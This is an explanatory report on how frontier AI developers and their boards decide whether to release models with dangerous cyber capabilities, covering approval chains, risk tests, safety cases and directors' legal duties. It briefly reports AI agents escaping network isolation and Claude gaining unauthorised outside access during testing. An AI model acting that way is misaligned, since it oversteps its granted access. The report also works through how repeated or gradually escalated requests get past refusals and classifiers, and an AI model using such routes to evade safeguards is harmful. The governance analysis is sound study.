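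Meta dated its new framework 7 April 2026 and announced it a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a report on Muse Spark, the first model in a new series. Outsiders therefore could not have seen the new standard before Meta's staff applied it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows that the rules had some effect. Tests without safeguards indicated a probable High rating for chemical and biological risk, and Meta added safeguards before making Muse Spark the model behind its assistant, Meta AI. Meta also reported that Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for cyber misuse than comparable models did.

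### How open weights change the decision

Meta may keep a model within its own products or publish the weights. The same officers decide in either case, but before publishing weights they have to consider that attackers could retrain the model to remove its refusals or improve its hacking skills.

Meta requires extra tests before it publishes a model's weights. Staff train the model on material from the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do in an attacker's hands. They must also test whether the safeguards hold against someone who can retrain the model.

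As a result, one model can have two risk ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that uses several AI agents and reasons for longer. It rates that version "moderate or lower risk" when people use it within Meta AI, but the rating does not apply to published weights. If Meta moved from a closed to an open release, it would have to update its public report promptly.

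Meta's framework does not require a more senior person to approve an open release. This is a weakness because Meta cannot take back published weights, and the extra tests only make a mistake less likely.

### The delayed Muse model

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed in September 2026 that the company had delayed launching a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

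Like OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay suggests that safety concerns can hold up a launch, but it does not show who made the decision. Under the framework, the chief AI officer or the director could have asked for more tests, and Zuckerberg could have announced their decision. He could also have ordered the delay himself. He used the announcement to argue against an industry-wide slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta's own process as sufficient.

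### Microsoft's delegates and Amazon's senior leadership

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough, staff test its dangerous capabilities directly and try to get its best performance. They must record their methods, assumptions and results, and any doubts about whether the tests are valid. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside testers.

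The executives receive this material with a recommendation for release. It must include arguments that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers will get the model in a secure form. Microsoft also makes the executives responsible for judging whether staff tried in good faith to discover the model's full capabilities, so executives who approve a dangerous model cannot simply blame a weak report.

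Microsoft identifies these executives only by their responsibility for AI governance and does not limit how junior their delegates may be. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) names Natasha Crampton as chief responsible AI officer. Under the framework, the person in that post reviews changes to the framework, but this does not make her the person who approves releases.

Microsoft promises to pause development and release if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Unlike Anthropic's remaining duties to delay, this promise does not depend on what competitors do. But Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, so the promise binds it only if its executives are willing to conclude that the safeguards have failed.

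Amazon is more specific about who must be told about a dangerous result. If a model exceeds the cyber threshold, the evaluation team must report it to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and reviews how well they worked before making a "go/no-go decision".

Amazon does not specify whether those three people are the senior leadership that decides, or whether they all have to agree. The chief security officer might therefore be able to block a launch, or might only have a right to be informed. The framework also leaves open whether the senior vice president, who heads the team that built the model, helps to approve it.

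### xAI's new framework

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has a newer framework than the other four companies. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June and covers significant risks from the development, deployment and release of its frontier models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version of 30 December, had a similar scope and stated that it complied with California's AI safety law.

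This scope includes release decisions but does not establish who makes them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability provisions in all 12 company policies it compares, including xAI's. It puts Google and Meta in the same category, so this label doesn't show that xAI has a named decision-maker.

### More reviewers, but a more distant board

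Large listed companies put models through reviews that also cover many other products. Meta has a mandatory risk review for every launch and a separate team that checks how product groups manage risk. Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central check before release. Google adds legal and compliance reviews.

These reviewers have an advantage over staff at a company whose main product is the model, because a lawyer or security manager who works across Google's business depends less on the success of one Gemini launch. Google can also better afford a delay because it earns money from advertising and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue from their models to pay for the next ones, so holding one back costs them relatively more.

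A company can add reviewers without adding anyone who can stop a launch. A legal team may approve the contract terms without examining whether the model can write exploits, assuming that the safety team has done so. The safety team may have found a problem but be allowed only to report it. Splitting the review among several groups improves the decision only if someone sees all the evidence and has the authority to act on it.

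Directors at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are also further from the decision than those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic must send its Risk Reports to the board, and OpenAI's safety committee can demand reports from executives. None of the other four companies' frameworks expressly requires anyone to tell the board before a dangerous model is released, so a director who would object might learn of the release only after customers have the model. Amazon's board oversees shops, warehouses and a cloud business as well as AI models, and a single release may never reach its agenda.

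## How do decision-makers weigh cyber harm against the benefits of release?

Decision-makers can judge a release by four tests, and a model can pass some and fail others. They can check whether the model's abilities cross a capability threshold. They can set a limit on residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards. They can count only marginal risk, the danger the release adds to what other models and tools already pose. Or they can weigh the harm the release might do against its possible benefits.

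This example uses invented figures for Finch, the imaginary model made by Marlow. Finch's hacking skills exceed Marlow's capability threshold. Staff estimate a 3% chance that someone would use Finch for an attack costing over $1 billion within a year of a general release with safeguards, which is above Marlow's limit of 1%. But a rival already sells a similar model that most attackers would use if they couldn't get Finch, so the release would raise the total chance of such an attack by only 0.5 percentage points. Defenders using Finch would also repair enough flaws to lower the chance by 2 points. Giving Finch only to vetted security teams would add 0.1 points of risk, and their repairs would remove 1.8.

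| Test | What Marlow compares | Result for Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Finch's abilities with a level set in advance | Marlow needs stronger safeguards and a formal decision |
| Residual risk | A 3% chance of a major attack with a limit of 1% | No general release |
| Marginal risk | The total danger with and without the release | A general release is acceptable if Marlow tolerates an extra 0.5 points |
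| Harm against benefit | Added and prevented attacks for each kind of release | Trusted access is slightly better, with a net reduction of 1.7 points against 1.5 |

If Marlow's executives could choose the test after seeing these results, they could justify almost any decision. A safety framework limits them only if it specifies in advance which test they must use.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly uses a threshold to decide when to start a review and residual risk to decide its outcome. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does not have benefits among the factors it considers, so a very useful model with poor safeguards should fail. But the chief executive may accept "any residual risks", and the framework does not restrict his reasons, so he can weigh benefits at that point.

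The SAG's standard is also vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that they do. For this reason, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic has moved from limiting residual risk towards weighing risks against benefits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must still report the residual risk from each threat, and admit when that risk is significant even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. Readers of a Risk Report can therefore judge a model on residual risk alone, which is a stricter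 test than the one Anthropic applied.

### How a safety case supports a decision

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google requires one at its critical level. Suppose Marlow wants to show that it can give Finch to 200 security teams and keep the chance of a major attack below 1%. It might argue that only approved people can use Finch and that its staff would notice misuse before much damage was done. As evidence, it could report how often testers managed to open accounts under false names and how long staff took to spot misuse that testers had planted. A reviewer who disagrees can then identify the claim that fails.

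Version 2 of OpenAI's framework suggests three claims about malicious users: that they cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors will stop them in time, and that the people with access will not misuse it. OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims.

The same structure works for the other tests if the main claim changes. That claim could be that the model is below a threshold, that a release adds little danger, or that the benefits outweigh the harm. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced predefined tests with a requirement to make a positive case that its models were far enough from its thresholds, reasoning that predefined tests might miss new risks.

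A safety case can also miss routes to harm, because the people writing it can only cover the ones they have thought of. A safety case for OpenAI's July cyber evaluation might have relied on the agents' isolation from the internet, but the agents escaped it. OpenAI has since written that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. The paper is about training, but the same difficulty applies to releasing a model.

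### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests. As an illustration, suppose a safeguard has that same chance of refusing each harmful request, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.915^10, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%. After 26 attempts, it reaches 90%. To keep it to 10% over ten attempts, the safeguard would have to refuse about 99% of requests.

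Real attempts are not independent, so the same refusal rate can lead to different chances of success over ten attempts. If they were independent, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. If the safeguard treats a given request the same way every time, repeating it doesn't help, and the chance stays at 8.5%. But attackers also learn from refusals. If each failure raised the next attempt's chance by two percentage points, at least one of the ten would succeed about 86% of the time.

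Some evidence suggests that persistent users can get past a model's refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused the UK AI Security Institute's test tasks, the testers often needed only a few more tries to get it to comply. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 warning that refusal rates and single-prompt tests can mislead. A model may respond safely at first, then give harmful help after the user gradually changes the context.

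Additional safeguards can make up for a model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of the harmful requests that the model would have answered. Only 0.85% of all harmful requests then get through, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 8%. If requests disguised well enough to get past the model often get past the classifier too, so that it blocks only half of them, that chance rises to about 35%. Companies therefore need to test their safeguards together as well as separately.

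Monitoring limits how many attempts an attacker can make. If Marlow closes an account after three refusals, an attacker who faces only the model's own refusals has about a 23% chance of success instead of 59%. The attacker can open another account, so OpenAI suggests measuring how many accounts testers can create undetected and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak.

Layered safeguards work only if they are switched on. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the production safeguards it had turned off would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

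Even a reliable figure for the share of harmful requests that the whole system blocks would not settle a release decision. It does not show how many attackers will try, or whether a request that gets through will yield a harmless fragment of code or a working exploit. It also leaves out the defenders whom the safeguards block, so a model that refused every request would score 100% despite being useless.

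### The case for giving defenders access first

The strongest benefit companies claim for a dangerous cyber model is that defenders can use it to repair software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage, possibly a temporary one. If defenders use this period to fix flaws that attackers would later have found, they keep some of the benefit after open-weight models catch up.

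The argument depends on flaws being fixed after they are found. Someone has to confirm the flaw, tell the software's maintainers, and write and test a fix. Users then have to install it. Until they do, they remain exposed, and the published fix may even help attackers find the flaw.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Project Glasswing's vetted partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. The company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated critical or high, but the report doesn't include the number that had been fixed.

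The public evidence on repairs is much less impressive. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity examined the ledger in which Anthropic lists the flaws it has found. On 2 November it contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. It had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes since 8 September.

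In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) presents the 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger as Glasswing's total for seven months. The real number is probably higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and partners can repair their own software without an entry in it. Garrity traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells security products and Garrity is openly sceptical of Glasswing, but the ledger's figures are Anthropic's own. Even if the real number of fixes were ten times the ledger's, it would be less than 6% of the findings.

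The people who check and repair flaws are the likely bottleneck. Anthropic introduced a scanner in October that leaves more of the checking to the maintainers of open-source projects. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity, and had nine still to assess. This is a small sample from one project, and Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but time spent rejecting false reports leaves maintainers less time to repair real flaws.

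Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because the programme succeeded and users installed the fixes before attackers could act. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing these flaws with equally serious ones that no programme had found.

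OpenAI's programme has produced similar evidence. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI said in November its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers of Linux, with proposed repairs. The repairs should save the maintainers work, but they still have to check each one, and OpenAI did not report how many they had accepted.

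Trusted access also creates risks, since attackers can take over accounts and approved users can misuse the model. OpenAI reported more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models (train copies on the models' answers). Admitting more defenders may lead to more vulnerabilities being fixed, but it also gives attackers more accounts to target.

Anthropic varies access according to the user's work. CNA describes a Defense tier for work such as analysing malware, a Red Team tier for organisations that test systems through authorised attacks, and a Specialized tier for a small group that tests safety-critical systems such as power grids. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

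Critics of trusted access can also object that it favours large organisations. Glasswing began with about 50 partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic has since let open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws apply for the Defense tier. But a small hospital without a security team would gain little from access to the model, because it needs its software suppliers to deliver the repairs.

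Access to repairs can also be unequal. Lightwell, a programme run by IBM and Red Hat, found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, the shared components programmers use to build software. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that Lightwell adapts fixes to the older versions its customers use, while everyone else waits for the public release. The same problem could arise in an AI company's access programme, though Lightwell is not one. A company that counts repairs as a benefit of limited release should therefore count how many reach people outside the programme.

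### When a rival has already released a similar model

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. A company may then argue that holding back its own model achieves little. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow this argument, but under different conditions.

| | OpenAI, version 2, section 4.3 | Anthropic, version 3.4, section 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk |
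| What the company may do | Lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability | Go ahead despite the high total risk |
| What it must do | Judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; acknowledge the change publicly; keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it | Explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its assessment, what the benefits are, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation |

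OpenAI's clause ties its minimum safeguards to a rival's, so a careless rival can make that minimum very low. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the third condition with slightly stronger ones. The main constraint would then be the first condition, about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

The SAG may also consider other companies' models in its ordinary assessment of safeguards, even when the three conditions are not met. A competitor's release could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing a change in its requirements. With Astra, OpenAI publicly relied on the strength of its own safeguards.

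Anthropic's clause requires more explanation, and in some cases approval by the board and the trust, but sets no minimum relative to competitors. The benefits Anthropic may count include its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. That benefit may be real, but it is hard to measure and would support almost any release that keeps the company at the frontier.

It sometimes makes sense to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools. If a free tool already finds a flaw, a model that refuses to point it out mostly inconveniences defenders. But small risks add up when every company reasons this way. If ten companies each release a model that adds half a percentage point to the chance of a major attack, together they add five points, though each can truthfully call its own contribution small. Each release also becomes part of the baseline used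 to judge the next one.

A fixed baseline, like Google's, avoids this problem. When OpenAI chooses which dangers to track, it asks whether the harm would be possible without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021, but the comparison in section 4.3 changes as the market changes.

Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which each company weakens its safeguards because the others have. AiNews read OpenAI's clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

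OpenAI replies that the third condition is there to prevent such a race. It stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level or below, though two companies could still lower their safeguards in turn if each responded to the other's weakest release. Anthropic replies that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful will set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity adds that the company's earlier policies had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI partly accepts this, since it prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep.

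The replies explain why one company might not want to hold back alone, but they do not reduce the combined risk. The companies themselves look to common rules to do that. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers need to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. On 1 December, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared standards to keep cautious companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman left open how the standards would be enforced.

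### Can a company put a number on the risk?

Marlow's 1% limit was easy to apply because it was a number. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also includes numbers, but only for the size of the harm. Version 2 of its framework does not specify an acceptable probability of that harm, such as one in 100 or one in 10,000.

To estimate such a chance, or the expected cost, a company needs a risk model. A simple one multiplies the number of groups that might attack, the extra chance of success that the AI model gives each group, and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose Marlow's experts think that 100 to 1,000 groups would try within a year, that Finch would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, and that a successful attack would cost $10 million to $500 million.

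The expected damage ranges from $1 million a year with the lowest figures to $10 billion with the highest. If Marlow reported only a middle estimate of $100 million, it would hide this 10,000-fold range. Better tests of Finch would narrow only one of the three inputs, and not by much if the tests included no defenders, as was the case in AISI's Zero Energy tests.

The main argument against precise limits is that a company can give a guess more authority than it deserves. Anthropic's experience supports some caution. Its first policy included a sixfold safety buffer for its evaluations. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the gap between current models and a dangerous threshold should be. It has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice this year because the definition was hard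 to apply.

OpenAI's proposal for common standards would base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Because perplexity measures general ability, a company using such a limit would still have to work out how much cyber harm its model could do.

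Words such as "low" and "sufficient" obscure the uncertainty. Two executives can agree that a risk is low while one has in mind a probability a hundred times higher than the other's. Even a very wide range can be useful. If new safeguards would cut Finch's effect on attackers by 90%, the highest estimate would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Marlow would still not know the true figure, but it would know that the safeguards matter more than arguing further about the middle estimate.

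Marlow could also decide before testing that the highest estimate must stay below $2 billion. Finch would then fail without the new safeguards and pass with them. The chief executive might still be able to release Finch without the safeguards, but he could not claim that it had passed.

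## Can a board stop a release that the chief executive wants?

A board can stop a release only if its members learn of it in time, understand the evidence, and are willing to oppose the chief executive. Formal power alone may not be enough, since OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was back in the job five days later. There appears to be no public record of a board or board committee blocking or delaying an AI release that the chief executive wanted.

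### What directors need besides a veto

Directors usually meet only a few times a year and learn about the company mainly from the managers they oversee. Suppose Marlow's board committee gets a two-page summary reporting that testers found no serious jailbreak in Finch. If the summary leaves out that the testers had only three days, the committee has little reason to use its veto. Its members need the full test report, or the right to question the head of testing without the chief executive in the room.

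Directors also need enough technical knowledge, or an adviser of their own, to recognise that three days is too short. A director who owes his seat to the chief executive, or whose fortune depends on the next launch, may understand the problem and still not object.

Even a well-informed and independent director can do little if the file arrives too late. In this example, Marlow's staff have forgotten to test whether a thief could use Finch through a stolen account.

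| Day | Notice after approval | Consent before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Staff send the test results to the chief executive | Staff send the test results to the chief executive and the committee |
| Tuesday | The chief executive approves the release | The chief executive asks the committee for consent |
| Wednesday | Marlow releases Finch | The committee's adviser notices the missing test |
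| Thursday | The committee receives the results and the decision | The committee withholds consent until staff run the test |
| Friday | A director notices the missing test and objects | Finch is still inside Marlow |

Under the first rule, the director who objects on Friday is asking Marlow to withdraw a product from customers who already have it. Those customers would keep any exploits they had already built.

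OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but OpenAI does not need the committee's consent to release a model. Anthropic usually sends its board a Risk Report after the two responsible officers have approved it.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the board never set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if the directors knowingly failed to respond to signs of wrongdoing ("red flags") that the system produced.

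In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was vital, but no rule required its managers to tell the board about it. They reported on general "operational issues" and decided for themselves whether to include food safety. According to JD Supra, the court held that a board cannot leave such reporting to managers' discretion when the risk is "essential and mission critical".

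In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery reached a similar decision about Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that managers gave the board safety information only when they chose to. They also alleged that the board had not treated the first crash as a warning. The court let both parts of the suit go ahead.

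The safety of a model that can break into well-defended systems is probably as central to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell. Directors who hear about cyber tests only when the chief executive mentions them would therefore be in a weak legal position. They have also had warnings, including the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

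The duty requires directors to stay informed and respond to warnings, but they remain free to decide which products to release. A board that received a full report on Finch, asked sensible questions and approved the release would normally have met the duty, even if criminals later used Finch to shut down a port.

### Why these claims rarely succeed

Wachtell Lipton's *The Delaware Supreme Court Refines the Rules of Risk Management* (2019) explains that directors who fail to monitor a risk have traditionally been liable only for an "utter failure" to attempt a reasonable reporting system. The DealLawyers.com post *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) adds that shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Even after Marchand, such a claim remains "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", a phrase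 repeated in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

The Blue Bell and Boeing decisions only allowed the suits to continue. The Blue Bell suit then settled for $60 million and the Boeing suit for $237.5 million, so no court found the directors liable after a trial.

AI companies' directors might have a further defence, because courts are more willing to find a breach when a board ignored legal requirements than when it misjudged a business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or allowed the company to break the law. A director who approved a dangerous but lawful AI release could rely on that case.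 The defence weakens as states pass AI safety laws, because a company that breaks its own safety rules may then also be breaking the law.

Shareholder suits are also poorly suited to OpenAI's structure, because the SSC belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders. State attorneys general are the main outside enforcers of that board's duties.

The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, partly because directors depend on them for timely information. The defendant was the company's head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of failing to deal with sexual harassment. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes the ruling as a clarification of existing law.

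At an AI company, a head of safety who is a corporate officer and learns of a serious failure may therefore have a duty to report it upwards. This could help the board even if the chief executive would prefer that it were told less. But the law has limits. In the same litigation, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors five weeks later (Goodwin, 2023). The directors had taken some action on harassment, and an imperfect response is usually enough to defeat a claim of bad faith.

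### What public benefit status changes

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must generally pursue the long-term interests of its shareholders. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also consider other people's interests. Anthropic says its board has to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

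This gives directors more legal room to delay a profitable model. It doesn't require them to, because Delaware's statute protects almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike, if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A hospital that lost its records to an attacker using Finch could not sue Marlow's directors for striking the wrong balance, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can bring that claim.

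OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California forbid its directors to accept a serious safety risk for the sake of revenue, but an Anthropic director could lawfully give some weight to both safety and revenue.

### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had a body for reviewing releases well before it created the SSC. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board, a review group rather than a board of directors, was to examine models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

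Microsoft reportedly ran an early test of GPT-4 without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine in 2022, although OpenAI had advised against the test.

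Microsoft's statement and this account can both be true, since the joint board may have reviewed GPT-4 before its general release in March 2023. If the account is right, the board's approval was a formal requirement that Microsoft could ignore because it could run the model itself. A company can make such a requirement harder to ignore by setting up its servers to block a new model until the reviewers enter their approval.

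The test also raised the question of what OpenAI's directors knew. Windows Central reports that Altman did not share the information about India, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. In 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial, former directors and executives described other failures. Musk had accused the company and Altman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

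Tasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified that Altman once told the board the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when it had reviewed only one (Courthouse News). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the same review (Particle, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Another former director, Helen Toner, said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto 2026).

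These witnesses had reasons to defend their own conduct, since McCauley and Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and Murati briefly replaced him. But they gave sworn evidence and described similar problems. Toner's example is the least serious of the three, because ChatGPT was based on a kind of model that OpenAI already offered to developers, and managers may not have expected it to matter so much.

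The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's expert witness, Schizer, said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. He assumed that Musk's lawyer would prove this conduct, so his testimony is not evidence that it happened.

OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may be why Musk sued, but it does not refute McCauley's claim. Minutes of the meeting and the Deployment Safety Board's list of approvals could show whether the claim is true. The directors could also have used these records to check Altman's statement at the time if the review group had reported to them directly.

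### The dismissal that lasted five days

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test in India as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

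OpenAI gave a different account in March 2024, when it announced that WilmerHale, the law firm it had hired to investigate, had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. The firm concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The accounts overlap more than they seem to, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told them about safety reviews without believing that any product is unsafe.

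The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman and no duty to increase shareholders' profits. But Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that OpenAI reinstated him after five days and that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

Murati's role shows how weak the board's position was. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her describing Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She still supported his return because she believed OpenAI might otherwise fall apart.

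A board that delayed one model by two weeks would probably meet less resistance than the directors did in 2023. Employees would keep their chief executive and most of the value of their shares, and the board could point to a specific failed test, whereas the directors in 2023 gave the public only a vague reason. But if the chief executive refuses to accept a delay, the board can enforce it only if it is prepared to dismiss him, and directors know from 2023 how badly that can go.

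### Has a board ever delayed an AI release?

OpenAI has since given its directors a better way to intervene. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board and see the information the board gets about AI safety. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential.

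GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of safety concerns stopping a launch. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes those concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither Saachi Jain nor Altman publicly credited the SSC or the board with the decision.

A lack of public vetoes is poor evidence either way of whether a board can stop a release. A committee that examined ten models and obtained better safeguards for three of them might never have to vote against a launch. Its public record of ten releases and no vetoes would look the same as that of a committee that received ten sets of slides after the launches and asked no questions.

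Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, since directors may speak more freely if rivals and journalists won't read their doubts. A committee could still publish how many releases it reviewed, how many days before launch it received the evidence, and how often it required changes. These figures wouldn't reveal a vulnerability or identify a director who disagreed.

### Risk committees and chief risk officers

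A risk committee has more time for test results than the full board, which also has to deal with pay, accounts and strategy. The committee's minutes can also show what it knew. Neither Blue Bell nor Boeing had a board committee responsible for its central safety risk. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for a board committee.

Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, which KSL.com carried, names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known as a specialist in AI or computer security, although Novartis has to satisfy regulators that its drugs are safe before selling them. The two responsible officers, not this committee, normally approve Anthropic's Risk Reports.

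A chief risk officer works full-time and can follow a model from its first tests. The Federal Reserve requires large American bank holding companies to have one, who reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. Because of the second reporting line, the chief executive can't simply keep bad news from the board. But creating the post is not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022 and failed the following March.

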